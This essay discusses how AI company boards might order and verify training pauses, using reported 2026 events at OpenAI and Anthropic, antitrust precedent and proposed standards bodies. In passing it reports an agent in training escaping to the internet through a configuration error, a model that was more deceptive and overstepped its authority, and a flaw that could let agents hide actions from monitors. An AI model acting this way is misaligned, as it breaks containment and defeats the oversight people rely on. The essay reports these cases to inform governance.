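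OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

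OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September use "we" throughout and mention neither the board nor the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee may have approved the pause or asked for it, but the company did not say so.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run after meeting requirements it had written itself. Within weeks, an agent in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. The company had removed many internet connections after July but kept some for tasks such as logging and authentication. During the September pause, teams of AI agents it sent to attack these services found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had also tested its research systems this way in August, and evidently missed a lot. A board that set the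 conditions for restarting could have required an outside team to test the systems before the run resumed.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. Nobody outside the company is known to have checked the repairs before the restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

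A board could easily understand why GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Jain said the model gave up less often on hard tasks but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authority or for telling users clearly what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was also more deceptive than the earlier model in internal tests. The article describes the release as scrapped, but OpenAI later cited the model as an example of holding models back when the company needs more time.

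On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company decides whether its safeguards are sufficient at each stage. It said these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether either group had any part in the decisions above.

Even less is known about Anthropic's pause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Yet Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company had said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both statements can be true because the company could suspend some training tasks without pausing a whole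 model. Anthropic's directors should know which work stopped, who stopped it and what had changed when it resumed.

### Why a pause chosen by managers proves little about the board

A board that orders a pause depends on managers to tell staff to stop, explain the delay to investors and decide when the work is safe to resume. Managers who oppose the pause could comply slowly, define the paused work narrowly, or return every week with a new argument for restarting. None of the 2026 pauses is known to have tested whether a board could overcome such resistance.

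The pauses showed that a halt is practical. OpenAI stopped important training twice and shelved a model without losing most of its staff, so managers will find it harder to tell directors that a short pause would destroy the company. However, employees may resist a pause ordered by directors they barely know, even if they would accept it from a chief executive they trust.

Better evidence would be a case in which managers recommended going ahead, the directors refused, and the work did not proceed until the directors were satisfied. The closest examples are the two delays that the SSC's chair says the committee requested, but managers may not have objected to them.

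A board could prepare for a real disagreement by separating the decision to stop from the decision to restart. Staff have to be able to stop a dangerous run within minutes, which is faster than any board can act. Restarting is rarely so urgent. OpenAI's September pause lasted about a week, which was long enough for directors to meet, question the security team and vote. A board could let many people stop a run but require its safety committee to approve restarting the most dangerous ones. It would also need someone who doesn't report to the head of research to confirm from computing-use records that the work had stopped.

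### Would a pause just help rivals?

Executives' usual objection to a pause is that rivals will not join it. The company would lose its lead and the revenue and talent that support its safety research, and a less careful company would build the dangerous model anyway. The public might then be worse off than if the careful company had carried on.

Anthropic made a version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. It said the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safety measures while others continued without strong ones. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

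The argument is serious because a company that stopped for a year would probably fall far behind and have little influence over how others built the technology. But if every lab adopts the exception for companies without a lead, only the company in front could ever have to pause, and in a close race no company would. Each board could then defend its decision even though the industry never slowed down.

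The argument also depends on how long the pause lasts. Two weeks is about an eighth of the usual gap between major models. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced its August pause, so the pause evidently did not stop OpenAI from competing. Its full effect may appear later, though, because the largest run OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra.

The strength of the argument from competition also depends on what the company is trying to fix. If its agents are breaking into other organisations' computers, repairing its own controls reduces the danger even if nobody else slows down. The argument is much stronger against a long pause meant to give society time to adapt, because the time gained depends on how fast everyone is moving.

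Rivals may also follow a company that pauses. In August, Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Less than a month later, Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's pause may not have influenced him, and a board shouldn't count on rivals following, but a company that has already paused can ask others to do the same without seeming hypocritical.

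### Acting alone, by agreement or by law

A board can fix most of its own company's problems without anyone's permission, but it cannot slow the industry. It can order better monitoring, cut off internet access during training, restrict a release, bring in outside reviewers and give officials the evidence.

Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that, at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. American competition law makes such coordination risky. The Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to delay their products are limiting what customers can buy. Companies and people harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

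AI companies that agreed to pause together might break antitrust law, even if their motive was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap, dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of it. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous.

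Companies have legally safer ways to cooperate. Each can read a rival's announcement and decide independently to pause, because antitrust law prohibits agreements, not similar decisions. They can also develop a common safety test, which is easier to defend than an agreement on release dates or the speed of research. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, although a favourable answer would not stop a private lawsuit. Congress could remove the remaining risk by passing an exemption.

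The labs have also proposed a joint standards body. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. At first, labs would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, they could be required to pass the tests before selling models in the United States. He said the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary, according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*.

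OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month, its reported name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs had first wanted federal oversight and were now reportedly planning a body of their own. Hassabis had hoped to have one running before the end of the year, but the companies do not appear to have announced a launch.

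Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules. This federal oversight gives FINRA its power over unwilling firms and much of its protection from competition law. A voluntary body run by AI labs would have neither, so labs could leave if they disliked its findings or sue if it excluded them.

Such a body could also favour its founders. In the 1980s, steel companies filled a meeting of a fire-safety association with their own recruits to vote down a standard that would have allowed plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Supreme Court upheld a plastics maker's damages award. Hassabis's plan calls for a board with a majority of independent technical experts, which would help if the labs did not choose all of them.

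In June Amodei argued for something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. It would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary body, although no American agency can easily control what Chinese labs train at home. Under either approach, a test 30 days before release would have missed the internal research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

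British legislators have noticed this gap. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists controls on training and internal use, along with a "power to stop", among the gaps in current regulation. The government's AI Security Institute is taking a softer approach for now. In October it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would help companies develop best practice and was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

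### Halting useful work by mistake

A board can also take a warning too seriously. The chief executive may be wrong, or may have another reason to want a pause. When Altman raised the idea of a joint pause in September, OpenAI had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. A pause in training could free some capacity for paying customers. There is no evidence that this motivated him, and OpenAI had plenty of real safety problems, but a director should ask who else benefits from a delay.

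Mistaken halts can harm the public as well as the company. In September, OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's own systems as a test when they found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used across the web. The tool's developers then released a fix. If the board had banned all use of advanced agents, the company would have lost these tests, which were meant to make training safe, and attackers might have found the flaw first.

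To judge whether delaying a release is worthwhile, a board needs to know what staff would do with the extra time as well as how dangerous the model is. Suppose a month's delay would deprive users of benefits worth $1 billion, while a disastrous release would do $40 billion of damage. If repairs made during that month would halve the chance of disaster, the delay is worthwhile when that chance is above 5 percent. If the repairs would reduce the chance by only a tenth, it has to be above 25 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody can put a sensible dollar value on some disasters.

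The directors can approve a halt for specific repairs that ends on a set date unless they vote to renew it. They could reasonably order a two-week halt on thin evidence, since waiting for proof might take longer than the halt. A six-month halt should require an independent test. The directors should also exempt safety research that can continue securely, as OpenAI did in August when it moved that work into its new protected systems first.

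Before each renewal of the halt, someone should make the best case for restarting, preferably someone with nothing to lose from a longer halt. Directors with a stake in a competitor should not vote. The minutes should record the halt's expected benefit as well as its cost, so the board can later check whether the repairs achieved anything.

If the warning turns out to be wrong, the directors should tell the staff so and lift the halt quickly. They should not punish an executive who gave the warning honestly, even if the mistake was expensive.
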